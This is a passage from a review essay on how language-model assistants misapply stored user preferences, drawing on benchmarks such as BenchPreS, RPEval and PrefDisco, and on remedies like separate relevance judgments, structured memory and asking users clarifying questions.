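| Ministral 3 14B | 79% | 66% | 9.04 | 3.32 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 91% | 77% | 9.51 | 1.84 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 99% | 90% | 9.44 | 1.06 |

Gemma identified 99% of the preferences it should suppress, yet its ordinary answers still reflected those preferences almost completely. The main fault is in deciding whether to apply a preference rather than in writing the answer, but the model makes this decision less well when it also has to write an answer.

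### A bias towards applying

A model could make worse decisions because it has become less able to tell the two kinds of preference apart, or because it now leans towards "apply" in every case. Jang and colleagues distinguished these explanations with a score taken from the model's probabilities for the two labels:

score = log p(apply) − log p(suppress)

A score of 0 means that the labels are equally likely. Suppose the model only has to judge whether Ruth's love of jokes suits a letter to the tax office, and the score is −1. The probability of "apply" is then about 27%. On BenchPreS, telling Ministral 14B to write an answer after judging raised its scores by an average of 2.44. The same increase would take Ruth's score to 1.44 and the probability of "apply" to about 81%, although nothing about Ruth or the letter has changed.

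This instruction raised the average score by 0.30 to 5.17 across the 12 combinations. When the researchers replaced it with a control instruction to write "Task completed.", the average score changed by between −1.07 and +0.19, so the second step alone does not explain the bias.

Models still ranked applicable preferences above inapplicable ones about as well as before. The change in AUC was within the researchers' margin for noise in 11 of 12 cases and just outside it in the other. But the margins for the smallest model were wide and its AUC fell on all three datasets, so it may also have lost some ability to tell the two kinds of preferences apart.

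One remedy is to measure the average rise on a fifth of the data and subtract it from the score before the model chooses a label. On BenchPreS, this raised Ministral 8B's share of correct "suppress" labels from 15% to 71% on the remaining data. The effect on final answers could be much smaller. On the RPEval requests with explicitly stated preferences, leak scores fell by at most 0.43 points, and Gemma's did not change. The method also requires labeled examples and access to the model's probabilities, which many commercial services do not provide.

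A simpler remedy is to ask for the labels in a separate call and include them in the prompt for the answer. This produced the low leak scores in the table's last column, and the answers still reflected the preferences that did apply. Leak scores on RPEval stayed between 4.47 and 6.22 because the models labeled its preferences less accurately. More reasoning did not help; GPT-OSS-20B's leak score on BenchPreS was 8.04 at its lowest reasoning setting and 8.06 at its highest.

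A bias towards applying preferences could also explain a result from *BenchPreS*, which found that models that follow preferences more strongly also misapply them more. A model with this bias will use more preferences, whether or not they suit the task. A benchmark that measures only whether models use stored preferences will therefore favor the models with the strongest bias.

### A lively home and a moody cat

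*How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* shows the same problem at the level of individual words. In one example, a stored preference describes a user who enjoys a lively home full of people and often organizes small reunions. The user then asks for Valentine's Day gift ideas for a cat that has been a bit moody. The researchers marked words from the preference that had nothing to do with the cat, such as "lively" and "reunion", and measured how likely the model was to produce them. Adding the preference to the prompt made these words much more likely, when they had almost no chance of appearing before, and the answer shifted towards the idea of a party.

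The researchers call this attraction bias. The mechanism is plausible, but the analysis covers only one example. A higher probability is also not a fault in itself, because even a relevant preference can affect the answer only by making some words more likely. The harm occurs when the preference is irrelevant and nothing offsets the increase.

RPEval also tests whether models can judge if a preference should be ignored, support the answer or dominate it. When the correct choice was "ignore", people chose it 86% of the time, but four models did so only 6% to 38% of the time. This seems to conflict with Jang and colleagues' results, in which models correctly suppressed 74% to 81% of explicit preferences from the same benchmark when they only had to judge whether to apply them.

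The two studies used different models, but the difference in instructions may matter more. Jang and colleagues told the model that it was an expert at judging whether preferences apply. The RPEval instructions described it as a personalized assistant choosing a strategy for its answer, which may introduce the same bias as an instruction to write. The RPEval instructions also included "support" as a compromise, while Jang and colleagues required a choice between two labels. Neither study tested these explanations on the same models.

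RPEval's proposed remedy, RP-Reasoner, considers how the user phrased the request:

P(intent | request, preferences) ∝ P(request | intent, preferences) × P(intent | preferences)

The last term is how likely someone with these preferences is to want them used. The term before it is how likely that person is to phrase the request this way if they do want them used. A user who wanted a party for the cat would probably have mentioned guests, so the wording suggests the user's love of gatherings is irrelevant. The system approximates both terms by having a language model rank the possible intents.

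With an ordinary prompt, GPT-4.1 correctly ignored a single irrelevant preference only 6% of the time. The rate was 2% with a reminder that some preferences might not apply, and 70% with RP-Reasoner. When there were several preferences at once, GPT-4.1 still treated all of them correctly in only 26% of cases, up from 1%.

### Three failures that look alike

When an assistant uses a preference where it doesn't belong, the answer alone does not reveal why. There are at least three possible failures:

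| Failure | Example | How to detect it | What could help |
|---|---|---|---|
| The preference is not general | Ruth wants short emails but a full explanation of her diagnosis | Compare the prediction with Ruth's own choices about health information | Evidence from the target setting, or a question to Ruth |
| The model wrongly judges the preference relevant | The assistant treats Ruth's love of parties as relevant to a present for her cat | Have the model judge relevance without writing an answer | Better reasoning about the request, and a record of where each preference came from |
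| The model judges correctly but applies the preference anyway | The assistant labels the love of parties irrelevant, then suggests party hats for the cat | Compare the model's separate judgment with its answer | A separate call for the decision, or a correction for bias |

A better model could fix the last two failures, but if Ruth's emails contain no evidence of how much she wants to know about her illness, even a perfect model could not learn that from them.

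In MemoryCD, a history of book purchases mostly failed to help with kitchen goods. Tastes in books may not predict tastes in kitchen goods well, or the models may have used the evidence badly, and accuracy scores alone often can't distinguish these explanations. PACIFIC gives a clearer case of misuse, since adding mismatched preferences lowered accuracy even though the useful ones were still in the prompt.

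CUPID, BenchPreS and RPEval are poorly suited to detecting the first failure because their labels don't come from real users. An RPEval label records what annotators and a language model consider reasonable, so a real cat owner who did want a party would count as an error. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* takes a more direct approach by showing users answers that use their stored information in different ways and asking which they prefer.

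### Separating memories without losing transfer

Retrieving the stored preferences most similar to a request can easily bring up the wrong ones. RPEval gives the example of a user who likes music with a strong rhythm and asks for something to help them sleep. Because both texts concern music, a similarity search finds the preference, and the assistant recommends fast tracks. RPEval also tested using this kind of similarity to choose between "ignore", "support" and "dominate", and the choice was right only 36% of the time, barely better than guessing. *OP-Bench* (2026) found that memory systems retrieve records even when none is relevant, and that models then give those records too much attention.

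*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the term cross-domain leakage for the inappropriate use of stored information from another area of life. Organizing the memory can reduce it. In *Mitigating Over-Personalization in Language Models via Structured Memory*, Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues sorted the same stored facts into fixed domains instead of supplying them as a single list. This reduced leakage in six of seven models without changing the models.

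Measuring leakage alone can't show whether an assistant still transfers preferences when it should. An assistant that used nothing from outside the current domain would have no leakage, but it could not infer from someone's preference for cruelty-free cosmetics that they might want similar cleaning products. A fair test of a method for reducing leakage would include both requests where a preference from another domain should apply and requests where it should not.

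Preferences learned in different domains can conflict. Suppose Ruth's travel history shows that she loves long walks, but her conversations about health mention a bad knee. Both matter when she asks an assistant to plan a holiday. An assistant that considers only one might plan a mountain hike or a week by the pool. A level walk with a bus stop halfway would take both into account.

The labels "apply" and "suppress" are too coarse to judge such an answer, because the assistant has to apply both preferences and let one limit the other. A test should therefore check separately whether the system found both facts and whether its plan fit them. Otherwise, a system that never found the note about Ruth's knee could pass by suggesting a level walk for some other reason.

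### Asking instead of inferring

An assistant could avoid much of this guesswork by asking Ruth how much detail she wants about her diagnosis. Her answer would be direct evidence about the new task, so the assistant would not need to work out whether her preference for short emails applies more generally. People may welcome some questions like this. In a user study reported in *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026), participants preferred assistants that left them in control, for example by asking before taking action. But they may not feel the same way about a series of questions about their tastes as they do about a request for permission to act.

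*PrefDisco* (Li, Bose and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models use such questions. It gave 21 models problems from ten existing benchmarks, in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and social reasoning. Each problem came with a simulated user who had hidden preferences about the explanation, such as its level of technical language. These preferences could change with the situation. In the paper's example, a woman wants precise medical terms when studying for an exam but plain language when facing an emergency herself.

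The models answered in three conditions: with no information about the user, after a conversation of up to five turns in which they could ask questions, and with the full list of preferences. The main score works like the retained share. It is the percentage of the gap between the no-information and full-list answers that a model closed by asking questions.

The score was negative in 61 of 210 combinations of model and benchmark (29.0%), meaning that the attempt to personalize produced a worse match than a generic answer. (An earlier workshop version of *PrefDisco* reported 42.6%, with 22 models.) Sixteen of the 61 failures were slight, with scores less than 5 points below zero. But the successes were also modest, since no model closed more than about 40% of the gap on any benchmark.

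These failures show that personalization can go wrong even when the information comes from the user during the task. They are not evidence that transfer does harm, because the models had no history from any other setting.

One likely reason is that the models asked too few questions, about 1.5 on average. Asking more questions correlated with better matches (0.445). But forcing models to ask more improved results only on social reasoning and worsened them on mathematics and science.

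Personalization also reduced accuracy. The models solved 65.2% of problems with no information about the user, 61.8% when given the full list of preferences, and 60.1% after asking about them. Two-thirds of the drop therefore occurred even when the models didn't have to ask, apparently because they had to satisfy the preferences while solving the problem. Accuracy fell most in competition mathematics and rose on some social tasks. Both the users and the judges were language models, and the simulated users always answered accurately, so the study doesn't measure how annoying people find the questions or how hard it is for them to explain what they want.

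Whether a question is worthwhile depends on what a mistake would cost. Let p be the chance that a preference applies, g the benefit of applying it correctly, h the harm of applying it wrongly and c the cost of asking. If Ruth's answer settles the matter and the assistant follows it, the expected values are:

- apply without asking: p · g − (1 − p) · h
- ask first: p · g − c
- ignore the preference: 0

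Asking is the best choice when the burden of asking, c, is smaller than both p · g and (1 − p) · h, where p is the chance that the preference applies, g is the benefit of applying it correctly, and h is the harm of applying it wrongly. Suppose there is a 70% chance that Ruth wants a short explanation of her diagnosis. A correct guess adds 1, a wrong one subtracts 5 because she misses something important, and asking subtracts 0.2. Applying the preference is then worth −0.8 and asking is worth 0.5. For another work email, the chance might be 95% and the harm only 1. Applying the preference is then worth 0.9 and asking 0.75, so the assistant should write a short email without asking.

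Preferences from other settings can still help the assistant decide what to ask. An assistant that has read Ruth's emails could offer her a choice between a short and a full explanation of her diagnosis, and store her answer as a preference about health information only.
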